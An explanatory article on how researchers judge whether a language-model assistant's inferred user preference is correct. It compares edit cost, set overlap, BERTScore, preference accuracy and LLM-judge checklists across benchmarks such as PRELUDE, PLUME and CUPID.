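# Measuring whether an inferred preference is correct: text similarity and action quality in language-model assistants

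## How an assistant infers a preference, and what "correct" can mean

A language-model assistant is a program, such as Claude or ChatGPT, that writes text or carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. One user may want meeting notes as a short bulleted list while another wants full paragraphs, and few users state such preferences with every request. Preference inference is the attempt to work out these preferences from what users do, such as correcting a draft, supplying examples or picking an option. In one common approach, the assistant writes down what it inferred as a preference description, a short text such as "use bullet points, be brief". This text goes into the assistant's prompt (the text the model reads before it answers) when the user next asks for something similar.

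Researchers who build such systems can check whether the description is right by comparing its text with a reference description, or by having the assistant follow it and grading the output. The two checks can disagree. "Be brief" and "keep it short" are worded differently but probably lead to the same email, while "use emojis" and "use no emojis" differ by one word and lead to different emails.

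### Why write the preference down at all

Commercial assistants already keep notes of this kind. Claude adds topics to its memory during a chat and stores them as short files that the user can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If the user corrects an outdated company name in one file, Claude uses the correct name in every later conversation. Claude remembers communication preferences and working style as well as facts, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, which includes the example of how a user's manager likes updates written.

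An alternative is to retrain the model on each user's behaviour, which stores the preference in the model's numerical parameters rather than in words. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) argues against this on several grounds. Retraining a large model separately for millions of users is expensive. Training only a small set of added parameters costs less, but with either method, the safety tests that developers ran before release no longer show that the model is safe. Retraining for one purpose may also make the model worse at others. A written description of the preference leaves the model unchanged, and the user can read and correct it.

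There is also a case for retraining the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, retrains models on logs of the edits people make. The model can learn from these logs in three ways. It can imitate the user's final version, learn to rank that version above its own draft, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty to reduce. None of these requires a description of the preference. That is an advantage if, as Misra and colleagues point out, users may be unaware of some of their preferences and some preferences are hard to describe. Methods that have to put a preference into a phrase will struggle in those cases.

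Retraining also leaves evaluators with only the model's behaviour to grade. If the assistant writes a description of the preference, they can grade that too, but they must then decide whether the description or the behaviour determines if the assistant has understood the user.

### The PRELUDE loop

Gao and colleagues built a framework for studying this, PRELUDE (short for "PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits"), and several later experiments reuse or adapt it. The setting is a writing assistant that summarises articles or turns notes into emails. Each round has five steps:

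1. A task arrives. Call it x: an article to summarise, say, together with the request.
2. The assistant infers a preference description, f, from its record of earlier tasks, drafts and edits. In the first round there is no record, so f is empty.
3. The assistant writes a draft, y, with both x and f in its prompt.
4. The user revises the draft into a version they are happy with, y′. What drives the revision is the true preference, f*, which the assistant never sees. A satisfied user changes nothing, and then y′ = y.
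5. The assistant incurs a cost, c. This is the edit distance between y and y′: the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turn one text into the other.

The new edit is added to the record, and the next round begins. The assistant tries to minimize the total cost over all rounds, of which there were 200 in the original experiments. There is no separate practice period, so the edits an assistant learns from also count toward its total, and slow learning makes that total higher.

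Both f and f* can change from one round to the next, because the same person may want different things from different documents. Gao and colleagues give each document source its own f*, with five sources for summaries and four for emails. The user wants the summary of a news article to be a story for young children, with short sentences and playful language, but wants the summary of a film review to use questions and direct answers. The assistant isn't told a document's source, so it has to work out which past edits are relevant as well as what they mean.

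The user in these experiments is simulated by the language model GPT-4, with f* in its prompt. The first prompt shows GPT-4 the article, the draft and f*, and asks for a yes or no on whether the draft is good for someone who would love this style. A second prompt asks it to revise the draft only if the answer is no. The first prompt is needed because GPT-4 always edited the draft when asked directly for an edit, even if the draft already satisfied f*. However, Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that simulated users did not edit as people did.

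In one published example of a round, the task is to summarise a Wikipedia article on Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic, and f* is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant has no preference description yet, so it writes ordinary paragraphs. They open with the province's beaches and its popularity with tourists, then explain that the capital was named after silver clouds Columbus saw over a mountain. The simulated user turns this into a list, with separate lines for the location, the capital, the founding in 1502, the destruction of the town in 1605, and so on. The list keeps many of the facts but little of the phrasing, so the edit cost is high.

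The assistant might now infer "bullet points, brief" from the two versions. When the next Wikipedia article comes in, the assistant is prompted to summarize it for a user who prefers that style. If the draft is a terse list, the simulated user may well answer "yes" at the first stage and leave the draft unedited.

PRELUDE does not specify how the assistant should infer a preference. Gao and colleagues propose a method called CIPHER. After a round with substantial edits, CIPHER prompts the language model for a short phrase that explains them, and stores the phrase with a numerical representation of the document. After a round with few or no edits, it stores the description already in use. For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the phrases stored for the most similar past documents (one or five in the experiments). If there are several phrases, the model merges them into a single f. CIPHER then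 puts f in the prompt.

### The assumption that links the text to the edits

The cost in step 5 depends on the draft, so it measures f only indirectly. Treating a low cost as a sign of good inference requires some link between having the right description and getting few edits. Gao and colleagues assume that if the assistant infers the true preference, so that f = f*, the user will make the fewest edits possible. In symbols, C(f*) ≤ C(f) for every f, where C(f) is the average cost when the assistant follows description f.

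According to a footnote, the cost may not fall to zero even when f = f*, because the assistant may be unable to use a correct preference well, or the user may make edits that do not fit their own preference. As an example of the first case, the true preference for summaries of research papers includes "skillful foreshadowing", but an assistant with those exact words in its prompt can still foreshadow clumsily or not at all.

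The assumption is also weaker than it may look. It implies that no description has a lower edit cost than f*, but a quite different description could have the same cost. It also doesn't rank the other descriptions. An f that captures two thirds of f* need not save two thirds of the edits, and could in principle save none if the missing third determines the format of the whole text. The inequality could also fail for a particular assistant, because the researchers wrote f* as a reasonable description of a style and did not search for the wording that works best on the model. A low edit cost is therefore some evidence that f resembles f*, but experiments are needed to determine how strong that evidence is.

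### Three senses of "correct"

In round 124, CIPHER inferred the user's preference for Wikipedia articles as "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". The true preference is "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Whether the inferred preference is correct depends on the definition of "correct".

If "correct" means the same words, the assistant did not infer the preference correctly, because the two texts have little in common beyond the word "bullet". Comparing words is still useful because a computer can do it instantly and get the same result every time, and nobody has to decide what a phrase means. It suits settings where preferences come in a fixed vocabulary. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses one such setting, a small grid on which an agent collects coloured shapes. Every preference there is a like or a dislike followed by one shape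 or colour, so two different entries are always two different preferences. In ordinary prose, different words can express the same preference, and a strict comparison would count "concise" as an error for "brief". Softer measures of text similarity, such as BERTScore, which matches words by their vector representations in a language model, can give credit for a near-synonym.

Judged by sameness of content, the inferred preference is only partly correct. Both descriptions include bullet points, and "concise" covers "brief", but the inferred description omits "parallel structure" and adds "factual". Splitting each description into its separable items, called preference components, makes this comparison easier. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, for instance, split "write as if the events could happen with emojis interspersed" into "write using conditional expressions" and "use emojis". This sense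 of "correct" is useful for repairing an inference method because it identifies the items that the method missed or made up. However, it requires someone to judge what counts as the same item. For example, "factual" may not be an extra demand, since any summary of an encyclopedia article ought to be factual.

"Correct" can also mean that the inferred preference leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Suppose the assistant tends to make bullet points parallel whenever it is prompted to use them, and sticks to the facts whether or not it is told to. The learned description and the true one would then lead to much the same summary, and the user would have nothing to complain about. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory works, includes a test of this sort. When a user who has mentioned being vegetarian asks for meal suggestions, the suggestions should be vegetarian,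 however the memory phrases that fact.

Behaviour is closest to what the user gets, so it is the natural standard for a finished product. But whether an inferred preference counts as correct by this standard depends on the assistant and the tasks. A weaker model might write inconsistently structured bullet points unless the prompt asks for parallel structure, and two descriptions of a preference that produce the same encyclopedia summaries might produce different letters of complaint.

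The content of a description matters as well as the behaviour it produces, because users can read it, and that is a large part of the case for writing it down. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that a description has advantages over putting a user's past examples straight into the prompt, because the user can view and modify it and it is easier to work with. Suppose a user likes short sentences, but the assistant's note reads "prefers a childish tone". The drafts might be acceptably short, but when the user opens the file and deletes this false and slightly insulting claim, later drafts get worse. Users may also want to move descriptions between assistants. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for moving Claude's memory to other companies' assistants, and a note that happens to work on one model may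 have a different effect on the next. For both purposes, the content of the text matters much more than its exact wording.

### Preference quality, action quality and the two baselines

In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call the two kinds of score preference quality and action quality. Preference quality scores the inferred description itself by comparing f with f*. Depending on the method of comparison, it measures similarity of wording or of content. Action quality scores what the assistant writes or does when it follows f, judged against f*. (The 2025 paper, which deals only with writing, calls this "generation quality".) PRELUDE measures action quality by edit cost and preference quality by preference accuracy, the share of rounds in which f has a higher BERTScore with its own true preference than with any other in the benchmark.

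Action quality is close to sameness of behaviour but not identical to it. Two different summaries can satisfy f* equally well, and most action-quality scores would be the same for both. This is harmless for a user who only wants a good summary.

A raw action-quality score means little by itself. An average cost of 250 tokens a round could be dreadful or close to the best possible, depending on how long the documents are and how well the model writes. Researchers therefore run the same assistant twice more on the same tasks. For the no-preference baseline the assistant gets no description at all, and works as it would for a stranger. For the oracle baseline it gets f* itself in every round, as if the inference had gone perfectly. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues treat these as the lower and upper bounds of performance and place every other result on a percentage scale between them:

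score = 100 × (result − no-preference result) / (oracle result − no-preference result)

Suppose the cost is 400 without a description, 100 with the oracle and 250 with the inferred preference. The inferred preference closes half the gap between the first two, so it scores 50%. These bounds are reference points, and a result can fall outside them. For example, a badly wrong description can raise the cost above 400, which makes the score negative.

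Gao and colleagues give two reasons for including an oracle. First, it checks the benchmark, because there would be little point in inferring the true preference if knowing it did not lead to low edit costs. Second, it separates the quality of the inference from the skill of the underlying model. An assistant that cannot foreshadow will fail at it even with f* in the prompt, so the failure lowers the oracle's score as well as the other methods' scores and is not attributed to the inference method.

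## Comparing wordings: exact match, BERTScore and preference accuracy

Scores that compare the text of an inferred preference with that of the true one range from checking whether the two are identical to comparing their word vectors, and they fail in different cases.

### Exact match and set overlap

Exact match is 1 if f and f* are the same string and 0 if they are not. A description that gets three components out of four right therefore scores the same as one that gets none. Set overlap gives partial credit. If A is the set of components in the inferred preference and B is the set in the true one, then

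IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of components the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. (IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the same quantity also goes by the name Jaccard similarity.)

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use set overlap in their grid game, where each user has exactly four preferences, such as "likes yellow", "likes circles", "dislikes red" and "dislikes squares". An agent that infers only the first three scores 3/4. If it also guesses "dislikes blue", the union of true and inferred preferences grows to five and the score falls to 3/5, so a wrong guess scores lower than leaving the preference out. The full PREDICT method averaged 0.49. An agent that makes four guesses scores 0.33 with two right and 0.60 with three right.

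Set overlap suits the game's fixed vocabulary, but it doesn't measure how harmful an error is. If a user dislikes red, writing "likes red" lowers the agent's score as much as writing "likes green" (a colour the user doesn't care about), but only the first error sends the agent after objects the user avoids.

The formula works poorly on preferences written in ordinary prose. For Wikipedia articles, CIPHER inferred the preference "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting", and the true one was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". No component in one is identical to a component in the other, so the overlap is 0/5. Counting single words instead of components is worse, because the inferred preference then scores about twice as high against the true preference for film reviews as against the one for Wikipedia articles. It shares one word out of twelve ("bullet") with the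 Wikipedia preference, which gives 0.08, and two out of eleven with the film review preference, "question answering style, direct, concise", which gives 0.18.

### How BERTScore works

Machine translation researchers had the same problem long before anyone inferred preferences from edits. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a standard translation score that counts shared words and short runs of words, rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning. BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of checking whether they are identical.

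The program splits both texts into tokens. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "bullet" gets a different vector in "bullet points" than in "bullet wound". The program compares every token in one text with every token in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text. The matching is "greedy", meaning several tokens may have the same match.

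Three averages come out of this:

- Recall, R: for each token of f*, take its highest similarity to any token of f, and average over the tokens of f*. Recall falls when f leaves something out.
- Precision, P: for each token of f, take its highest similarity to any token of f*, and average over the tokens of f. Precision falls when f adds something.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines the two and is the figure that people usually report.

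Suppose the true preference is "brief bullet points" and the inferred one is "short bullet lists, emojis". The similarities in this table are made up for illustration, and the comma is left out.

| True ↓ / inferred → | short | bullet | lists | emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| bullet | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| points | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.94, 0.98 and 0.93, so recall is 0.95. The highest values in the four columns are 0.94, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.85, so precision is 0.925. F1 is about 0.937. The assistant made up the preference for emojis, but "emojis" still scores 0.85 because it is matched with "points".

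Raw scores cluster near the top of the scale because even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version, which uses the average score of randomly paired web sentences as a baseline, b. They compute b from a million pairs for each language and model. The rescaled score is (F1 − b) / (1 − b). With an illustrative b of 0.83, the 0.937 above becomes 0.63. A perfect match still scores 1, a typical random pair scores 0, and anything less similar than that scores below 0.

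A negative BERTScore does not show that two descriptions contradict each other. In PLUME, the revised version of PRELUDE that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built, an empty description scores −0.50 because it has nothing to match. Descriptions written by their learning methods scored between 0.07 and 0.29, and the oracle scored 1.

### Preference accuracy

A figure like 0.29 is hard to interpret by itself. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem with preference accuracy, which turns BERTScore into a multiple-choice test among the true preferences in the task:

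accuracy = (1/T) Σₜ 1{ dₜ = arg max over d in S of BERTScore(fₜ, F(d)) }

Here T is the number of rounds, dₜ is the source of the document in round t, S is the set of all sources, and F(d) is the true preference for source d. "Arg max" means the source with the highest score, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores 20% on summaries, which have five sources, and 25% on emails, which have four.

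The result is easy to interpret, and it looked sensible in the original experiments. CIPHER's best versions reached 56.5% on summaries and 48.7% on emails. Two simpler methods, which learn a single description and apply it to all kinds of document, scored between 22% and 26%. This is roughly as expected, since the same description can't show which source a document came from.

But the score has only two values in each round, correct or incorrect. For Wikipedia articles, the exact true preference, "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", counts as correct. "Bullet points" alone would very probably count too, because no other summary preference mentions them. So might "bullet points, parallel structure, brief, sarcastic", even though "sarcastic" is wrong. Once an inferred preference is closer to its own reference than to the others, further improvement doesn't change the score, so an assistant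 could omit half of every preference and still score 100%.

The opposite error is also possible, because the mark depends on the other references in the benchmark as well as on f and f*. The four email preferences are:

- for personal problems: "informal, conversational, short, no closing";
- for reviews of papers: "casual tone, positive, clear, call to action";
- for tweets about papers: "engaging, personalized, professional tone, thankful closing";
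- for summaries of papers: "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing".

Two of these describe an informal style in different words, two describe a professional one, and three mention a closing. Suppose the assistant learns "casual, conversational tone" from the edits to its paper reviews. That is correct but incomplete, and because "conversational" appears in the preference for personal problems, BERTScore may well rank that one first. The round would then count as a failure. The summary preferences also overlap, with "short", "brief" or "concise" appearing in four of the five.

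When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran the email task, an assistant with an empty description scored 0.25, while the three learning methods scored between 0.04 and 0.07. Every method was told the document source in this rerun, so the low scores did not come from mixing up sources. These three methods had still learned something useful, since their average edit distance was between 13.6 and 21.9, compared with 30.5 for the assistant with the empty description.

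The empty description scored 0.25 because it is the same in every round, so the same reference always wins, and with four equally common sources that reference is right a quarter of the time. (It scored 0.20 on summaries for the same reason.) The low scores of the learned descriptions are harder to explain. Random guessing would also give about 0.25, so a score near 0.05 means that the learned descriptions were consistently closer to another source's preference than to their own. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest that overlap between the preferences may be the cause. Their raw BERTScores suggest that the multiple-choice step is at least partly responsible, since the learned descriptions scored between −0.25 and −0.04, better than the empty description's −0.40. The rerun was small, with five examples per user and five repetitions, and the same three methods scored 0.66 to 0.79 on summaries.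 Preference accuracy therefore doesn't always fail, but when a benchmark's references are poorly separated, it can rank an assistant that has learned nothing above one that has learned something.

To deal with this, PLUME gives each preference the same number of components, with as little overlap between them as possible. It also reports BERTScore directly, which correlated better with the quality of the assistant's writing than preference accuracy did. Neither step addresses the weaknesses of BERTScore itself.

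### Opposites

A score that averages word similarities will rate "use emojis" and "use no emojis" as similar. Continuing the invented example, suppose "use" and "emojis" each match their counterparts at 0.97 and the best match for "no" scores 0.85. Recall is 0.97, precision is 0.93, and F1 is 0.95, or 0.70 after rescaling. The opposite of the user's preference would score higher than "short bullet lists, emojis" did against "brief bullet points".

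Replacing a word with its opposite causes a similar problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) explain that models learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar surroundings, as opposites tend to do. They compared sentences with "Global warming is real", using a widely used model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. The similarity was 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations in which one sentiment word had become its opposite.

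BERTScore can still register an opposite to some extent. The largest test of this kind is *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), a set of 31,000 English translations with deliberate errors. Each error is a single change to a good machine translation, such as an added "not", a word swapped for its antonym or an altered number. *DEMETR* tested whether each metric scored the original above the damaged copy, using a human translation as the reference. BERTScore did so in 98% of cases, compared with 79% for BLEU.

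The size of the drop is less reassuring, because it doesn't reliably reflect how serious an error is. Karpinska and colleagues expressed each drop as a fraction of the drop caused by deleting the whole translation. For BERTScore, a wrong number produced a drop of 0.044 and a wrong gender 0.067, but putting the sentence in lower case, which doesn't change its meaning, produced 0.33.

BERTScore can give a wrong text that shares the reference's wording a higher score than a correct text that doesn't. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested this with German sentences that each had a faulty machine translation into English and two correct translations. One correct translation was written independently, and the other was a human correction of the machine's output that kept much of its wording. When the independent translation was the reference, the corrected translation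 scored higher than the faulty one in at least 97% of cases for every type of error. When the corrected translation was the reference, the independent translation scored higher than the faulty one in only 44% to 50% of cases for every type of error except untranslated words (73%).

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, separates meaning from wording more cleanly. Frias tested nine set-ups of models that give each text a single vector, rather than BERTScore, but the question is the same. The test used 80 pairs of short texts written by Frias. The second text in each pair either kept or changed the decision in the first, in either similar or different words. People naturally reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but change nearly every word when they restate it. In a comparison that followed this pattern, most set-ups rated every reversal as more similar to the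 original than every faithful restatement. When the amount of shared wording was equal, the two strongest set-ups gave a faithful paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons with a reversal, where chance is 50%. The set is small and has one author, but the results fit with the other two studies. These scores carry information about meaning, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it.

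How often this harms a preference benchmark depends on what inference methods write. An assistant never sees f*, so it is unlikely to copy the wording and insert a "no". The score is more likely to confuse two true preferences. In PRELUDE's emails, for example, a score that gives little weight to "no" may not distinguish "no closing" from "thankful closing".

### Qualifiers and long descriptions

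Many real preferences depend on a qualifier. An assistant told to "use emojis sparingly" might add one, while an assistant told to "use emojis" might add twenty. None of these studies tested "sparingly", but several tested similar changes. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports results on DEMETR for BLEURT, a relative of BERTScore trained on human ratings. Removing an adjective or adverb lowered the score by 0.05, on the scale where deleting the whole text lowers it by 1. Putting the text in lower case lowered it more, by 0.08. In Frias's tests of a system that checks whether rewritten instructions have kept their meaning, weakening "must" to "should" and changing quantities were among the hardest changes to detect, and both were harder than negation. These scores could therefore be less reliable for a preference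 such as "at most three bullet points" than for "no bullet points".

Retraining helps with some of this. Anschütz and colleagues trained a sentence model on about 62,000 examples, mostly sentences paired with a negated version or a paraphrase. On DEMETR, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and to antonyms from 0.07 to 0.24, but its sensitivity to a missing adjective or adverb rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. Truong and colleagues added hedged sentences ("probably", "it is unclear if") to the training data. Their model's similarity score for "is real" and "is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, but its score on general document search also fell, from 43 to 36. A benchmark designer can improve sensitivity to negation fairly easily, but would have to test separately whether the improvement extends to the qualifiers that users care about.

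BERTScore averages over tokens, so a single word affects the score less in a longer text. If one token's best match falls from 1 to 0.8, precision drops by 0.2/n, where n is the number of tokens in the inferred preference. (This ignores the word's effect on its neighbours' vectors.) The drop is 0.05 for a four-token description and 0.01 for a twenty-token one. With whole-text vectors, similarity can even rise when one text is negated. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. This is only one example, but it shows why it is risky to score a detailed preference description this way when it contains a crucial exception.

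Simple formulas can still outperform newer models, according to *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025). *SAGE* compared five recent embedding models, which turn text into vectors, from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Voyage with four older measures, including edit distance and Jaccard similarity (the set-overlap formula applied to words). The embedding models agreed better with human judgments of summaries, with a top score of 0.68 compared with 0.59 for the best older measure. But Jaccard similarity did better on "information sensitivity", scoring 0.91 compared with 0.79 for the best embedding model.

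The second result is weaker than it looks because the test of sensitivity partly favors Jaccard similarity. Goel and colleagues inserted filler text into documents or removed part of them, and checked whether the similarity followed the target curve 1 − p/(1 + p), or 1/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of text inserted or removed. If no words repeat, this equals the Jaccard similarity between a document and the same document with a proportion p of new words added, so Jaccard similarity was almost certain to pass the insertion test. On removal, where the curve doesn't match the formula, it did no better than the best embedding models. SAGE also reports poor results for every method on a test meant to separate harmless changes from changes in meaning. But the changes in meaning listed in its appendix are shuffled words and sentences, so the test shows little about whether these methods would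 detect a reversed preference. The benchmark doesn't include BERTScore, and most of its documents are far longer than a preference description.

### The case for text scores

Despite these faults, researchers still use text scores for practical reasons. BERTScore runs on a model of about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so scoring thousands of descriptions takes very little compute. Its scores are also repeatable if researchers keep the model and the rescaling fixed. Nobody has to write grading instructions or worry that a human or machine judge favours a certain style.

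BERTScore is also a clear improvement on counting matching words. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems, and it generally agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did. In a separate test of difficult grammar and vocabulary by Hanna and Bojar, BERTScore ranked correct translations above faulty ones 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. These results are for whole sentences, though, and BERTScore agrees most strongly with human ratings when researchers average over many sentences to compare entire systems. A preference description is often only a few words long, and researchers usually need to know whether that single description is correct.

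BERTScore can also lose its advantage over simpler measures. Gröner and Chiou used it to compare an assistant's drafts with a simulated user's edited versions, and found a correlation of −0.99 with edit distance. In that setting, BERTScore added almost no information beyond edit distance. This may be partly because drafts the user left unchanged get a perfect score on both measures.

Text scores are most useful for catching large failures while a method is under development. If a software change lowers the average BERTScore of several hundred descriptions from 0.25 to the level of an empty description, something has probably broken. Smaller differences are harder to trust. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared two versions of PREDICT, one that splits its descriptions into short components, matching the format of the true preferences, and one that leaves them as longer compound phrases.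 Splitting raised the BERTScore from 0.15 to 0.27 on summaries and from 0.13 to 0.23 on emails. But a language model that graded the resulting texts against the true preferences gave the two versions almost identical marks.

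## Comparing content: checklists and model judges

A language model can compare two descriptions by meaning, so it can accept "concise" as a match for "brief". Researchers give the model both descriptions and prompt it to act as a judge. The judge can give one grade for the whole description or check each preference component separately.

### One grade for the whole description

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use a single grade in PLUME. Their judge, Preference Similarity, is GPT-4o prompted to act as an experienced editor. Given the inferred preference and the true one, it must first analyze how they would affect a user's writing. It then rates their similarity on a five-point scale, from "not at all similar" (0) through slightly, moderately and very similar to "extremely similar" (4).

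The analysis step focuses the comparison on the intent of each preference. One PLUME user wants text in the style of a tweet. Assistants often inferred only parts of that style, such as emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags. These parts share almost no words with the true preference, but a judge that considers the resulting text can give them partial credit. However, the judge, GPT-4o, has to predict that text because it isn't given what an assistant writes under either description. Its prediction may be wrong for a model that is weaker or tends to write differently.

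The grades are also coarse. The oracle's description is the true preference, yet its average grade was 3.87, so GPT-4o sometimes rated a description as less than extremely similar to itself. Real inference methods score close together near the bottom of the scale. PROSE, the method that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues propose, keeps revising its description until the assistant's text resembles the user's. It averaged 1.49, while two versions of CIPHER averaged 1.44 and 1.46. Those gaps are within the measurement error, although drafts written with PROSE's descriptions followed the true preferences much better. A developer also can't tell from a grade of 1.5 whether half the content is missing or the description is complete but padded with false items.

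### Splitting descriptions into checklists

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates those two errors with a benchmark of simulated users whose preferences depend on a person, place or tool in their lives. One user, a cartographer, wants numbered sections and formal language in documents for an environmental agency, but bullet points and informal language in documents for a technology hub. The assistant gets eight earlier conversations, in which the user hints at such preferences through feedback, and has to write down the preference that applies to a new request.

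The scoring has four steps:

1. GPT-4o turns each description into a checklist of at most four yes/no questions, ideally one for each preference component.
2. It compares every question from the inferred preference with the full text of the true one, and marks the question as fully covered (1), partly covered (0.5) or not covered (0). The average mark is the precision.
3. It compares every question from the true preference with the full text of the inferred one in the same way. This average is the recall.
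4. F1 combines the two averages. As with BERTScore, false additions lower precision and omissions lower recall.

In symbols, with Q(f) for the checklist made from description f:

precision = (1/|Q(f)|) Σ match(q, f*), summed over the questions q in Q(f)

recall = (1/|Q(f*)|) Σ match(q, f), summed over the questions q in Q(f*)

For example, CIPHER inferred the preference "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting" for Wikipedia articles, where the true preference was "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The marks below are illustrative.

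| Question | Taken from | Compared with | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary concise? | inferred | true | 1 |
| Is the summary factual? | inferred | true | 0 |
| Does it use bullet points? | inferred | true | 1 |
| Does it use bullet points? | true | inferred | 1 |
| Does it use parallel structure? | true | inferred | 0 |
| Is it brief? | true | inferred | 1 |

Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. Set overlap gave the same pair 0/5. The checklist also shows that the assistant should have left out "factual" and included "parallel structure".

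Some of these marks are debatable. A judge might mark bullet-point formatting as partly covering parallel structure, since the items in a good list usually have the same form. That change would raise recall to 0.83 and F1 to 0.74. The checklist for a true preference has only 2.9 questions on average, so a single judgment can change one user's score a lot.

The result also depends on how GPT-4o splits the text into questions. Kixlab's documentation for *prefmatcher-7b*, a cheaper judge from the group behind CUPID, gives an example checklist with four questions. One asks whether a document provides a "detailed" framework, and another asks whether it provides a "systematic" one. An inferred preference that covered only those two would have a recall of 2/4. If "detailed and systematic" had stayed together as one question, the same preference would have a recall of 1/3.

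### Opposites again

Under the judge's instructions, a description "covers" a question if both evaluate the same or similar aspects of a response, whatever their wording. Read literally, this means "use emojis" covers the question "Does the text avoid emojis?", because both are about emojis. This could affect scores on CUPID, where many preferences come in opposing pairs. For example, a chemistry teacher wants slides for a regular class to put pictures first and slides for an advanced class to put written explanations first. An assistant that confused the two classes would infer the opposite of the right preference, and a judge that applied the instructions literally could give it full marks.

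The results suggest that GPT-4o does not usually make this mistake. A third of CUPID's histories include a conflicting preference from a similar context. If opposites earned credit, these histories should be easier than ones without a conflict, but eight of the ten models Kim and colleagues tested scored lower on them. Their published agreement figures don't separate out opposites, so the error rate is unknown. Anyone reusing the method could check for this error by adding a few reversed preferences.

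Neither CUPID's marks nor Preference Similarity can go below zero, so an opposite preference can't score lower than an irrelevant one. The same is true of set overlap.

### Agreement with people

To test the judge, Kim and colleagues recruited 90 people to mark checklists against preferences, with three people marking each pair. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.769 between GPT-4o's marks and the majority vote, and 0.467 among the annotators.

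GPT-4o agrees with the annotators' majority vote more than the annotators agree with each other, partly because a majority vote removes some individual quirks and is easier to match than any one person's answers. Kim and colleagues also dropped the questions on which all three annotators gave different answers, and these were probably the hardest. The 0.769 is good evidence that GPT-4o follows the usual reading of "covered", but an individual's reading often differs from the usual one, and a preference benchmark is supposed to measure what an individual wants.

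Model judges agree more closely with humans on other tasks. *iPrefBench* (2026) has 130 phone tasks in which the request leaves out something the agent needs to know. Its model judges matched human labels with a kappa (a related statistic) of 0.90 on recall and 0.82 on precision. Those labels describe an agent's messages during a specific task, and such messages are probably easier to judge than whether one abstract requirement covers another.

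### What the models scored

CUPID contains 756 histories, three for each of 252 invented people. In the first, the relevant preference stays the same throughout. The second adds a conflicting preference from a similar context. In the third, the user's preference reverses partway through. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the material. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the cases by hand.

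Each of the ten models did two tasks. In the inference task, it wrote down the preference it inferred, and the checklist method scored the result. In the generation task, it answered the user's new request, and GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer satisfied the true preference. The table's last column shows the oracle baseline.

| Model | Inference (F1, %) | Generation | Generation, oracle |
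|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 7.16 | 9.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 7.68 | 9.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 6.47 | 9.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.6 | 5.78 | 9.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 44.4 | 6.54 | 9.43 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 6.46 | 9.20 |
| o3-mini | 39.5 | 6.76 | 9.72 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.9 | 6.14 | 8.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.2 | 4.93 | 8.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 4.76 | 7.36 |

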